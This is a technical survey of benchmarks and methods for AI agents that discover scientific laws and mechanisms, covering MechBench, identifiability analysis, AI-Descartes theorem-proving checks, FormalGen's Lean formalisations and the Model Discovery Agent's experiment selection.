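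MechBench scores a mechanism by using it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone does not give. Kepler's law, for example, relates a planet's distance to its period but does not include force. The mechanism submitted with it is therefore used to calculate the planet's acceleration toward the Sun. With Newton's inverse-square pull, Saturn's acceleration is about 1/91 of the Earth's. An agent that submitted Kepler's law with a pull proportional to 1/distance would get 1/9.5, so it would pass on the law and fail on the mechanism.

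The table shows results on the core set. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex. 机器之心 does not name the agent software for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Law recovered | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism missed when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score for mechanisms, but it still does poorly on harder problems. When the researchers had made five changes to a mechanism, it recovered half of the laws but only 12.5% of the complete mechanisms.

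Finding the law was only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty. When the researchers supplied the correct law, it recovered 45.00% of the core mechanisms, up from 13.75% without it.

The percentages for GPT-6 Astra correspond to 58 correct laws and 38 correct mechanisms out of 80 problems. It got both right on 33 problems, only the law on 25, and only the mechanism on five. In those five, the agent may have found the mechanism and then made an algebra error. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) uses a similar grid, with prediction in place of the law. It calls a correct mechanism that predicts badly an "unstable recovery" and a wrong one that predicts well a "predictive alternative".

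MechBench also checked for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations and removed problems where it found a reasonable one, though it may have missed some. This makes the test fairer, because an agent should not lose marks for failing to guess which mechanism was intended. But it means that MechBench only measures how well agents find a mechanism when the evidence points to one. A scientist with new data can't assume this, and an agent could score 100% on MechBench without ever recognising when its data fit more than one reasonable mechanism.

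Agents also overlook evidence they already have. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) scores hypotheses by whether they imply the right changes under conditions the agent has not seen. Giving agents a summary of how the measurements varied between conditions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, although the summary contained no new data. Telling them to keep careful records of their own findings added only about 2 points.

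Finding which parts interact is not enough either. In one test in *Unsatz* (2026), two agents both identified all 16 connections in a network of 12 parts. One used the correct kind of levelling-off influence and had a prediction error of 0.094. The other assumed every influence was proportional and had an error of 0.97.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance on research problems such as the flow of ice shelves. According to the abstract, agents predicted more accurately than human scientists, but according to a figure caption, the best agents only approached human accuracy. In both accounts, the agents fell well short on scientific insight, which is harder to score objectively than a number inside a mechanism.

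### One fluent story

In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that language models make non-identifiability more dangerous by hiding it. Scientists rarely observe causes directly. Nineteenth-century doctors, for example, saw that disease was common near foul smells, damp and crowding. These signs predicted disease well, but they fitted both the theory that bad air caused disease and the theory that germs did, because sewage smells and carries germs. More records of the same kind would not have shown which theory was right.

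McCormick worries that a language model faced with such evidence will produce a single convincing explanation. He calls this narrative collapse. Listing several factors avoids it only if the list makes clear which explanations exclude each other and what evidence would decide between them. A long conversation can make the problem worse, since later answers tend to elaborate on the first one.

The argument includes a short proof. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same data but give different answers to a question. A method that sees only the data gives the first answer with the same probability p whichever mechanism is true, and the second with probability at most 1 − p. It is therefore wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two mechanisms. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better language model can change this.

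McCormick accepts that the proof applies just as well to a human scientist. He thinks the new danger is that language models can easily produce such stories in large numbers. He leaves open how often they do so.

His own experiment used small neural networks and no language model, so it does not measure this. It simulates Gregor Mendel's pea plants. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, he got round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A false theory, in which one weighted coin makes each pea round three quarters of the time and another makes it yellow three quarters of the time, predicts the same ratio. For a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin theory still predicts 9:3:3:1.

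McCormick trained 60 networks on the first cross alone and 60 on several labelled crosses, then used all of them to predict the cross between the hybrid and the wrinkled green plant. Among the networks that fitted their data best, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. The closer agreement in the second group is expected, because it was also trained on that cross.

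*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the claim. It gives language models puzzles for which a computer can list every explanation that fits, such as all the causal diagrams consistent with some observations. The models mostly gave valid explanations, but as the number of possible explanations grew, they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the full set. Chen and colleagues asked for many explanations, so a user who asks for one will probably see even less of the range.

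### When good predictions are enough

A user may need only a correct forecast, whatever the mechanism. To an engineer who wants to know what will happen if a valve opens, two models that give the same forecast are equally useful. For this reason, *Model Discovery Agent* scores forecasts under new interventions instead of matching equations. McCormick agrees that mechanisms that give the same answer to a question are equivalent for that question.

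This is a good reply as long as the rival models make the same predictions about the interventions that matter. Suppose a pump delivers a drug, and the enzyme from the earlier example removes it. When the pump delivers 0.05 units per hour, models A and B both predict that the concentration will settle at about 0.50. If a doctor doubles the flow, both predict about 1.0. An experimenter could test dozens of such interventions and find both models very accurate.

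If the pump sticks at 12 units per hour, model B predicts that the concentration will settle at 300. A safety engineer could prove from model B that a patient who starts below 300 stays below 300. In model A, the enzyme can remove at most 10 units per hour, so the drug builds up without limit. If model A is correct, the patient could die even though the proof is valid and model B passed every test at low doses.

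One successful intervention can also support the wrong causal explanation. McCormick points out that reformers who blamed bad air often improved public health, because cleaning up waste removed germs along with the smell. Their theory would have misled anyone who removed the smell but left the germs in the water.

*Unsatz* contains a case where an agent's own revision caused this kind of failure. An agent using a DeepSeek model was modelling two populations at different feeding rates. It replaced a term that kept the second population in check, which lowered the error on its training data by 76%. The error on new conditions rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feeding rate, the revised equation was

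db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks when b is below 0.97 and grows without limit when b is above it. None of the agent's experiments at that feeding rate had gone above 0.97. In one test at another feeding rate, the threshold was 1.8 and the population started at 7.3.

Such a collapse was rare. Choosing the model with the lowest training error turned a success into a failure in only 7 of 720 attempts. Milder declines were common. The final model predicted worse than an earlier one in 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission.

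### Finding out what the data leave open

Identifiability analysis can reveal some of these problems before anyone relies on a model. The simplest form examines the equations for parameters that appear only as a product, such as the amount and speed of the enzyme. For complicated models, researchers can use simulation. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audits a published benchmark this way, in which agents try to discover physical laws. It fits a rival law to the true law's predictions in 65 permitted experiments at once, then checks whether any experiment separates the two laws by more than the noise. If none does, an agent's failure to choose the true law is not evidence that the agent reasons badly.

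A profile likelihood shows how well a data set determines one parameter. The modeller fixes that parameter at each of many values, refits all the others each time, and plots how good the fit is. A sharp peak in the curve means that the data determine the parameter, while a flat stretch means that other parameters can compensate for changes in it.

Suppose someone measures the enzyme's rate at concentrations of 1, 2 and 5, with an error of 5%, and the readings fall exactly on model A's curve. An ordinary fit returns Km = 100, which looks precise, but the profile shows that every value from about 20 to infinity is acceptable at the usual 95% level. Adding one measurement at 1,000 shrinks the range to roughly 88 to 113.

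When such a measurement is impossible, the modeller can report every adequate model. In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a simple way to do this: run a model with many random settings, keep all the settings that match the record well enough, and report the range of their predictions. The modeller still has to decide how close a match must be, and a stricter limit makes the predictions look more certain.

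McCormick would require something similar of researchers or companies whenever they present an AI system's output as a mechanism. They would have to list their assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, describe which rival explanations remain, and name at least one test that could prove their explanation wrong.

A safety claim can then cover every model in the set. With the three measurements at low concentrations, every acceptable version of the enzyme model has a Vmax above roughly 2.2, so the drug levels off in all of them if the pump can deliver at most 2 units per hour. Adding the measurement at 1,000 raises the limit to nearly 9. Both limits are lower than the 10 that model A alone would suggest, but they do not depend on having picked the right version.

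They do depend on the form of the equation. Some enzymes slow down at very high concentrations because the substance they break down also blocks them. No choice of Vmax and Km can reproduce this slowdown, and measurements at concentrations up to 5 might not show it. The drug could then build up even at 2 units per hour if the concentration were already high.

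## Checking models against physical law: AI-Descartes and FormalGen

Measurements alone could not distinguish between the three laws for the rod, but physical principles can. A uniform rod has no preferred direction, which rules out u_t = u_x, because under that law every pattern moves left. If nothing inside the rod produces heat, u_t = u is also ruled out, because under that law each point warms up by itself. Any mixture containing either term fails for the same reasons, which leaves only u_t = u_xx.

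This check required only two assumptions about the rod and no new data. Software can apply many such checks automatically, but some rule out far more models than others.

### From units to conserved energy

For small swings, a pendulum of length L takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to swing over and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Suppose a search has returned several candidate formulas for T.

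The weakest check is on units. A program stores the units of each quantity as a list of powers. Multiplying quantities adds the powers, taking a square root halves them, and adding two quantities is an error unless their powers match. L/g is in seconds squared, so T = 2πL/g fails, while √(L/g) is in seconds. The check also shows that the weight's mass cannot appear in the formula, because no other quantity there has kilograms to cancel it. But 2π has no units, so T = 5√(L/g) also passes, even though it gives a period 20% too short.

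Fitted constants weaken the check further if the program can assign them any units. For example, T = cL/g passes if c has units of 1/second.

Sign and range checks need a little more knowledge. An orbital period cannot be negative, so a sign check rejects the polynomial that gave Uranus a period of −600 years. A program can test a formula at many points, or an algebra package can try to prove that the sign is right over a whole range. In the earlier drug example, the body only removes the drug, so dx/dt must be negative at every dose. SINDy's equation, −0.847x + 0.353x², breaks this rule above x = 2.4, although held-out measurements did not reveal the error. A range check could also have caught the robot-arm programs that let the fingertip move more than 24 cm from the shoulder. These checks miss errors of size. For example, the equation dx/dt = −0.847x has the right sign at every dose but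 greatly overstates how fast the body removes large doses.

Limiting cases are situations so extreme that the answer is known in advance. When a pendulum's swings are small, the pull on it is nearly proportional to its angle, so doubling the swing doubles the speed along with the distance. The period must therefore settle at a fixed multiple of √(L/g) as the swings shrink. This rules out T = 5θ₀√(L/g), where θ₀ is the largest angle, because that period shrinks to zero. At the other extreme, a pendulum on a rigid rod, released almost exactly upside down, lingers there, and its period grows without limit. The usual correction for wider swings,

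T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ₀²/16)

passes the first test and fails the second, since it makes the upside-down period only 62% longer. Algebra software can calculate limits like these, but someone has to know what they should be, and a formula with the right limits can be wrong in between.

A symmetry check tests whether a formula gives the same result after a change that should make no difference. A pendulum released from the left has the same period as one released from the right, so replacing the release angle θ₀ with −θ₀ must leave the predicted period unchanged. A correction of 1 + 0.1θ₀ fails because its value changes with the sign of θ₀. The check cannot detect a wrong formula that is symmetric, and it rejects the right one if the system is less symmetric than it looks, for instance because of a magnet to one side.

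Conservation laws constrain the whole motion. Without friction, a pendulum's energy per kilogram,

E = ½L²(dθ/dt)² + gL(1 − cos θ)

stays the same, and a simulator can recalculate it after every step. Suppose the simulator holds the rates constant during each step, as the tank program did. For small swings, each step of h seconds then multiplies the energy by 1 + gh²/L. With a one-metre pendulum and steps of a hundredth of a second, the energy grows by about 10% in the first second and reaches nearly 2.7 times its starting value after ten, with nobody pushing.

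In chemistry, the corresponding check counts atoms. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, and a program can reject an equation with five because the oxygen atoms do not balance. However, a balanced reaction is still balanced in reverse, so this check would not catch the reversibility errors in the *E. coli* networks.

Nor does conservation of energy settle the pendulum's constant. A simulator in which gravity is 58% too strong produces exactly the period 5√(L/g), with g at its true value, and conserves its own energy perfectly. One way to settle the constant is with a stopwatch, since a one-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds and not 1.6. The other is a derivation. For small swings, Newton's laws give

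d²θ/dt² = −(g/L)θ, and so θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

A cosine repeats when its argument reaches 2π, which happens at t = 2π√(L/g).

### Building a law in, or testing for it later

A modeller can build any of these laws into the search, so that the program never proposes a formula that breaks it. This saves time and reduces the data needed. Alternatively, the program can propose formulas freely, then test them and discard or mark any that break the law.

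The difference matters most when the system doesn't obey the law. Suppose a pendulum loses 2% of its energy to friction on every swing. After 50 swings it has 36% left, and a swing that began at 20° has shrunk to about 12°. A search restricted to equations that conserve energy cannot find one that includes friction. Its best candidate predicts that the pendulum will swing forever at some constant, intermediate angle, and the researcher may blame the poor fit on noise. An unrestricted search can find the equation with friction, and the test then shows that this equation fits well but loses 2% of its energy per swing. The researcher can then decide whether to give up the equation or the assumption that energy is conserved.

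Some systems start with tests and turn the failures into constraints. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) had a language model translate two functions of Geant4, a particle simulator, to run on graphics processors. Each attempt went through formal, numerical and physics checks. When one failed, the system recorded the evidence, the assumptions behind it and a restriction for later attempts to satisfy. The share of attempts that passed the required checks rose from 55% to 90%. Recording the assumptions is sensible because a restriction based on a mistaken assumption would otherwise be hard to find and remove.

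### AI-Descartes

Most of the checks so far test one property of a formula. A stricter test is whether the whole formula follows from accepted theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, automated this test with a system developed largely at IBM. A symbolic regression program proposes formulas that fit the data, with units built into the search where they are known. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, then tries to prove each formula from a list of axioms.

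For Kepler's third law, the axioms describe two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ circling their common centre of mass, at distances d₁ and d₂ from it:

m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ and d = d₁ + d₂
G·m₁m₂/d² = m₂d₂w²
p = 2π/w

The second line balances gravity against the centrifugal force, w is the rate of turning and p is the period. The first line gives d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Putting this into the second gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, and so

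p = √(4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂)))

If a formula does not follow from the axioms, the prover can still measure how far it is from one that does. It tries to show that, for all masses and distances in some range, every period the axioms allow is within a given percentage of the formula's prediction. This does not require solving the axioms first, but it assumes they are consistent and complete, so that they allow only one answer.

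Cornelio and colleagues tried three sets of astronomical data. The table shows some of the formulas, in rescaled units. The last column covers the whole range of masses and distances in the data, including combinations that no system in the data has.

| Data | Formula for the period | Largest error on the data | Largest distance from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.6% | 0.5% |
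| With planets of other stars | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| With planets of other stars | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16% | over 55,000% |
| Binary stars | (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.3% | Prover ran out of time |
| Binary stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The prover could not derive any of the formulas. The one for the solar system leaves out the masses, which hardly matters when every planet orbits the same Sun. To detect such omissions, the system widens the range of one variable tenfold and checks whether the formula's distance from the theory jumps. The last formula in the table passes this test for all three variables. The paper counts it as a rediscovery of Kepler's law, which is fair if a person rounds its 0.9967 to 1, as a physicist would.

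Measuring each formula's distance from theory revealed things that the data alone did not. The third formula is within 11% of theory at the actual planets but very inaccurate elsewhere in the same range. The last formula fits its data slightly worse than its rival, but only the last formula has the right structure. The second formula misses some measurements by 8% but stays within 0.5% of theory, so if the axioms are right, those measurements are probably inaccurate.

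The next test was time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's law for the fractional change in a clock's frequency at speed v is

√(1 − v²/c²) − 1

where c is the speed of light. Given measurements from atomic clocks, the system did not recover this law. At 40 metres per second, it differs from the much simpler −v²/(2c²) by about four parts in 10¹⁵, far too little for the data to reveal. One candidate was −0.00563v², in the units of the data, where the simple approximation has 0.00556. It had the largest absolute error on the measurements of the four candidates in the paper. But the prover showed that it stays within 2% of Einstein's law from 37 metres per second up to 100 million, a third of the speed of light. A rival that fitted the measurements better stayed within 2% only up to 38.

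The last test was on gas sticking to a surface. In Irving Langmuir's theory, molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure P and to the number of free sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites, q. If S₀ is the total number of sites and K is the ratio of the two rate constants, the rates balance when

K·P·(S₀ − q) = q, and so q = S₀KP/(1 + KP)

S₀ and K depend on the material, so the prover looked for positive constants that would make a formula follow from the theory. The preprint *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) lists 14 candidate formulas, seven for methane on mica and seven for isobutane on silicalite. The prover derived two, showed that three could not be derived, and ran out of time on the other nine.

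Of the seven formulas for isobutane, the only one with a proof fit the data worst, with errors of up to 51%. Two others had errors of at most 10% and 14%. They have the form of Langmuir's law for a surface with two kinds of site, but the prover could not confirm this in time, so a user who kept only proven formulas would have discarded the better theory.

The simpler checks also revealed formulas here that make physically impossible predictions. One formula for methane fitted the data much better than the proven one, with a maximum error of 5% compared with 13%, but it predicts a negative amount of gas at very low pressures. Another predicts gas on the surface at zero pressure. Cornelio and colleagues tested for such faults after the search, and in some runs they also discouraged them during the search by adding a data point near zero.

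AI-Hilbert, a successor to AI-Descartes, searches for polynomial laws that agree with both the axioms and the data. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) criticises AI-Descartes for using the axioms only after selecting formulas, when it could learn from the axioms and data together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how AI-Hilbert produces an algebraic certificate that lets others verify the result. Including axioms in the search should help when data are scarce, but they can mislead it in the same way as the assumption of conserved energy.

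### FormalGen and chains of mechanisms

AI-Descartes started with formulas and worked back to theory. Another approach is to start with accepted mechanisms and combine them into new predictions. In November 2026, a system called FormalGen put 32 published mechanisms into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and combined them into nearly 60,000 chains.

Lean can check whether a chain's conclusion follows from its mechanisms as written, under the conditions attached to them. Suppose that in one mechanism a fibre swells in proportion to humidity, reaching 6% at a humidity of 90%. In another, a strip bends when one of its layers swells, provided that the swelling is below 5%. Lean will accept a proof that the strip bends according to this rule at humidities below 75%, but not at every humidity up to 90%, because the swelling reaches 5% at a humidity of 75%. Simulation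 and laboratory work are needed to test whether real fibres swell that much and whether the 5% limit is right for a real strip.

*Compositional Verification for Nature-Derived Material Design* (Marom, Zardini and Buehler, 2026) works out the mathematics of combining parts in a forerunner of FormalGen. Its example is a pine cone, whose scales bend as the humidity changes. The paper describes the cone at five levels, from fibres up to the whole cone, and requires the rate of change calculated from a more detailed model to match the rate in the coarser one.

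Take two fibres of lengths x₁ and x₂ that respond to humidity h:

dx₁/dt = h − x₁ and dx₂/dt = h − x₂

Their average length, X, then obeys dX/dt = h − X, so a coarser model can use X alone. If the second fibre responds twice as fast as the first, X alone no longer determines how X changes. At h = 1, lengths of 0 and 1 have the same average as lengths of 1 and 0, but the average grows at a rate of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

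When each level agrees with the next, the finest level agrees with the coarsest. Translating fibres into tissue preserves the rates, and so does translating tissue into the whole organ, so going from fibres to organ preserves them too. Marom and colleagues can therefore claim that the assembled system needs no separate validation. But the theorem requires exact agreement, and in real materials the levels agree only roughly. If each of the four steps between five levels were off by 3%, the errors could compound to almost 13%.

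The researchers translated the pine cone into a two-layer strip for a 3D printer, in which the direction of the printed lines replaces the direction of the fibres. They also swapped parts to design combinations with no direct counterpart in nature. They printed and tested four designs. The tests were necessary because the machine code that drives the printer contains no physics, and a proof about the design cannot reveal a badly printed layer.

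In an MIT article, Marom says that recombination can start "once we know that the relationships we mapped are valid". This condition is demanding at FormalGen's scale. If every chain has at least two links, the average mechanism is used more than 3,500 times across the chains, so one false mechanism from a published paper could undermine thousands of formally correct results.

### What the formal statement says

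Before Lean can check a mechanism, someone has to translate it into Lean, and a translation can be wrong without breaking any of Lean's rules. If a program defines a pendulum's period as the time between two consecutive passes through the lowest point, Lean will accept a proof that the period is π√(L/g). The proof is correct, but physicists define the period as the full swing over and back, which takes twice as long. Lean's main mathematical library also sets any number divided by zero to zero. The formula 2π√(L/g) therefore gives a period of zero when there is no gravity, although a real pendulum would never swing back.

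*Sage* (Zhang, 2026) calls this problem an "illusion of rigor". A translation can compile even if it drops a condition or applies to nothing. For example, if a theorem covers only pendulums whose length is both positive and negative, Lean would accept any formula for their period, because no such pendulums exist. Sage supplements the compiler's error messages with feedback on the translation's meaning. On one set of mathematics problems, it produced a faithful translation within four attempts 73% of the time, compared with 42% for an earlier system. In theoretical computer science, *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) reports faithful translations about 57–62% of the time.

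Physics papers also leave many conditions unstated. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe equations that depend on an unstated assumption that water cannot drain out of a material. If a language model copies such an equation into a setting where the assumption doesn't hold, the resulting solver runs without errors but calculates the wrong physics. Translating a paper into Lean can expose some of these assumptions, because a proof that needs an unstated assumption won't compile. When AI agents translated papers on chemical reaction networks for *Ripple* (2026), gaps in the papers turned up as compiler errors and counterexamples. But an assumption that no proof step needs can stay hidden.

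The largest success so far is in quantum mechanics. Koppens (2026), in *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*, gave AI agents the postulates of quantum mechanics and a well-known textbook on quantum computing. The agents translated 505 of the 509 items in scope into Lean and corrected 24 errors in the book. The library keeps the postulates in a separate layer, so a reader can tell which results depend on physics and which are pure mathematics. Most fields, including the biology behind a pine cone, lack postulates this settled.

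People still do much of the checking for meaning. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations, carries a notice that people must verify whether the translations are faithful to the originals. Physlib, a community library of physics in Lean, has more than 4,000 lines on units alone. Its human reviewers check every contribution for correct physics as well as correct mathematics (Tooby-Smith, 2026). *EconCSLib* (2026) makes this kind of review easier. A language model that has not seen the original paper translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical writing, and a person compares the result with the paper. This comparison would probably expose the half-swing period, if the person thinks to look at the definition.

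A faithful translation of a consistent theory can still be false, just as a properly normalised program can be. Cornelio and colleagues gave AI-Descartes a second set of axioms for time dilation, replacing the constant speed of light with the older idea that light picks up speed from a moving source, like a ball thrown from a train. KeYmaera X confirmed that the new axioms are consistent with one another, but they imply that moving clocks do not slow down. None of the formulas fitted to the atomic clock data came close to that prediction, even at the speeds in the experiment, so the measurements ruled the theory out.

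## Choosing experiments that tell models apart: the Model Discovery Agent

Atomic clocks could rule out the older theory of light because the rival theories predicted clearly different readings. A scientist can calculate in advance whether an experiment is likely to distinguish between two models this way, and an AI system can use the same calculation to decide what to measure next.

### How much an experiment should reveal

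The calculation starts with how uncertain the scientist is now. If p is the probability of each model, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely models give 1 bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. At odds of 99 to 1, only 0.08 bits remain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The best experiment is the one whose result should most change which model the scientist believes.

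In this example, the earlier enzyme models A and B are equally likely, and each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. At a concentration of 1, the models predict rates of 0.0990 and 0.0995. A reading of 1.1, about one standard deviation above both predictions, would raise the probability of B from 50% to only 50.01%. The expected information gain is about 0.00000004 bits. At a concentration of 1,000, the predictions are 9.1 and 16.7. A reading of 10 would favour A by about three billion to one, and the expected gain is 0.9997 bits. At a concentration of 100, the predictions are 5.0 and 6.7, and the expected gain is about 0.4 bits.

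The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956. George Box, after whom Box's Loop is named, and W. J. Hill published a method for choosing between rival mechanistic models in 1967.

A machine that also runs the experiments can carry out the whole cycle of hypothesis and testing itself. The robot scientist Adam did this with yeast. Its designers described the idea in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe an organism has but have not matched to a gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with gene databases to suggest candidate genes, then tested them by growing yeast. It could start about 1,000 experiments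 a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's goal as minimising the total cost of identifying all the genes, so a cheap experiment could be preferable to a slightly more informative one. But Adam's hypotheses only matched known reactions with possible genes, so they could not include a reaction missing from the model of metabolism.

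### A pool that can grow

Statisticians call a problem M-open if the truth may lie outside M, the set of models under consideration. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) similarly defines a family of models as misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true output. Most real problems are M-open, but Bayesian weights, such as those in Domke's experiments, only compare the models in M.

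Kevin Murphy of the University of British Columbia built the Model Discovery Agent (MDA) for this setting. As *Model Discovery Agent* describes, it starts with a pool of candidate models, some written by people and some by a language model. Numerical software fits each one to the data and gives it a weight. The simplest version approximates the marginal likelihood with a formula called the Bayesian information criterion:

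BIC = N · log(RSS/N) + C · log N, and weight ∝ e^(−BIC/2)

N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and C is the number of fitted constants. With 25 measurements, each extra constant divides a model's weight by 5, so it has to reduce RSS by at least 12% to offset this penalty.

Like LLM-ACES, MDA then looks for the experiment on which the candidates disagree most. Exact information gain is slow to compute for many models, so it uses a substitute, the weighted variance of their predictions:

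disagreement = Σ w · (μ − average μ)²

Here w is a model's weight and μ is its prediction. For the two enzyme models, the disagreement is 14.3 at a concentration of 1,000 and 0.00000006 at 1. Unlike information gain, this score has no upper limit. The enzyme version also ignores that faster reactions have noisier readings, so it may favour fast reactions too much.

After the experiment, MDA refits and reweights the models, then runs a predictive check on the best one. If the errors are too large, a language model receives the data and proposes new structures. For enzymes, it also receives the formulas already tried and where each one went wrong, and proposes six more formulas. After the start, MDA uses a language model only at this step. The enzyme version keeps at most 24 candidates, and cuts the pool to six when one model fits well and has over 90% of the weight. This saves time but can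 discard a model that would have been useful later.

### Fifty-seven enzymes

Murphy's first test used 57 simulated enzyme reactions from a benchmark in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026). Nine follow standard laws, and the other 48 have compound mechanisms. MDA sets seven inputs (four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity), and the simulator returns the reaction rate with 1% noise. MDA received three measurements and chose 22 more, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its language model. A run passed if the typical error on new conditions was below 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 5% for fast reactions.

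Murphy ran each reaction three times. With all 25 measurements, MDA passed 78.4% of the 171 runs, compared with 15.8% for the agent from *LLM-AutoSciLab*, which combines a language model with PySR. MDA also predicted better than a language model that forecast the rates from the data without writing a law.

The comparison with *LLM-AutoSciLab* somewhat favours MDA. MDA's pool began with the nine standard laws, so it had the right form from the start for nine of the 57 reactions, while LLM-AutoSciLab had to build every formula from general operations. LLM-AutoSciLab's developers had also tested it with larger budgets. Murphy found that with few measurements it tended to select overfitted formulas, because it compared some candidates' training scores with other candidates' validation scores. Correcting this reduced its error at ten measurements to about a ninth.

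Tests of MDA's separate parts are better evidence that the method works. At 15 measurements, a version limited to the nine standard laws passed every run on the nine reactions that follow them. Letting the language model add laws raised the pass rate on the other 48 reactions by 39.6 percentage points. On a sample of 12 reactions, choosing experiments on which the models disagreed cut MDA's squared error to 31% of its error with random experiments (uncertainty range 13% to 70%).

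The paper also lists the laws the two agents had found for three of the reactions after 15 measurements. In the table, E is the amount of enzyme, S is the concentration of the main substance, and k, K, a and n are constants.

| True law | MDA's law | MDA's error | *LLM-AutoSciLab*'s error |
|---|---|---|---|
| kES/(K + S) | The same | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and an effect of temperature | The true law times three extra factors | 0.033 | 0.750 |
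| kESᵃ | kESⁿ/(Kⁿ + Sⁿ) | 0.115 | 0.018 |

On the second reaction, MDA passed with a law that is partly wrong. The law includes extra factors that depend on the acidity, the product and a second substance, none of which affects the true rate. These factors do little harm to the predictions, but a chemist who read the law as a mechanism would conclude that the enzyme responds to acidity.

On the third reaction, MDA failed and the simpler agent from *LLM-AutoSciLab* passed. The true rate keeps rising with the concentration, but MDA's law levels off. The simpler agent had fitted a product of powers of all seven inputs, in which doubling the concentration always raises the rate by about 28%. This form happened to suit the third reaction, though it had failed badly on the second, where the fitted law included the temperature to the power of 25.8.

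### Glucose and neurons

The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. For each patient, MDA received two six-hour recordings of glucose and insulin, then chose four more from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. It had to predict the same patient's responses to 12 new combinations, given the first 45 minutes of each response.

Murphy reports that MDA forecast glucose much more accurately than any of the baselines, which included a linear time-series model, a version of SINDy and direct prediction by a language model. For insulin, which is easier to predict, MDA only matched the linear model and SINDy. MDA again had a head start, because people had supplied four sets of differential equations for its initial pool.

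For one patient, the language model proposed new equations after the third recording, adding a delay in how insulin spreads and another in the glucose sensor. These were sensible additions, since the simulator has a sensor delay and several delays in insulin's effect. But the weights can suggest far too much certainty. In one example, a single model had 99.81% of the weight after six recordings, even though no model in the pool could have been exactly right, because MDA's models had at most six hidden variables and the simulator has 13.

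The third test simulated neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and made their channels open and close partly at random. Six neurons each had one added feature, and most of these features were unusual. One neuron had a current that becomes visible when a pulse pushes the voltage down, so the ordinary pulses in the two starting experiments hardly revealed it. MDA chose eight more experiments from 90 patterns of electrical pulses and received 20 voltage readings from each experiment. It then had to predict six properties of the response, such as the number of spikes, for 24 new patterns.

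Versions of MDA that modelled the random channels had about 20% to 29% of the error of versions that left the randomness out. Both kinds predicted better than a language model working directly from the readings. The comparison is good evidence that modelling the noise helps. Murphy gave all the versions of MDA the same experiments and the same initial candidates, and switched off later proposals, so the comparison does not test the choice of experiments or the growing pool of candidates.

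### Language models that choose their own experiments

MDA calculates which experiment to run, whereas a simpler design would let a language model decide. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models choose experiments in ten simulated settings, from the growth of sea mammals to people's choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Because the researchers knew the true model in each setting, they could calculate how much information each chosen experiment offered and compare it with the amount offered by the best of 100 random experiments.

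The best language model at choosing experiments was GPT-4o, which is now old. Knowledge of the subject did not reliably help the models, which often predicted better when the prompt hid what the numbers meant. They sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept it after further experiments. A model that chose less informative experiments could still predict well, as Qwen-32B did in some settings.

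Gandhi and colleagues also let GPT-4o write a statistical program, fit it, and use it to plan further experiments. This did not consistently improve results, partly because the programs were too simple, for example fitting straight lines to curved relationships. An explicit model is therefore not enough if the agent relies on a single poor one.

Murphy later ran MDA on seven of the ten settings with Claude Opus 4.7. In the five where the task was to find a formula, it predicted at least as well as an adapted version of the agent that keeps one program at a time. In the other two, the agents did about equally well. In one of those two, a search for hidden signal sources, experiments chosen because the candidates' predictions disagreed did no better than random ones. A version that also tried to learn the sources' positions did worse than random. It kept measuring next to one suspected source,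 where small differences between candidates produced very large differences in their predictions.

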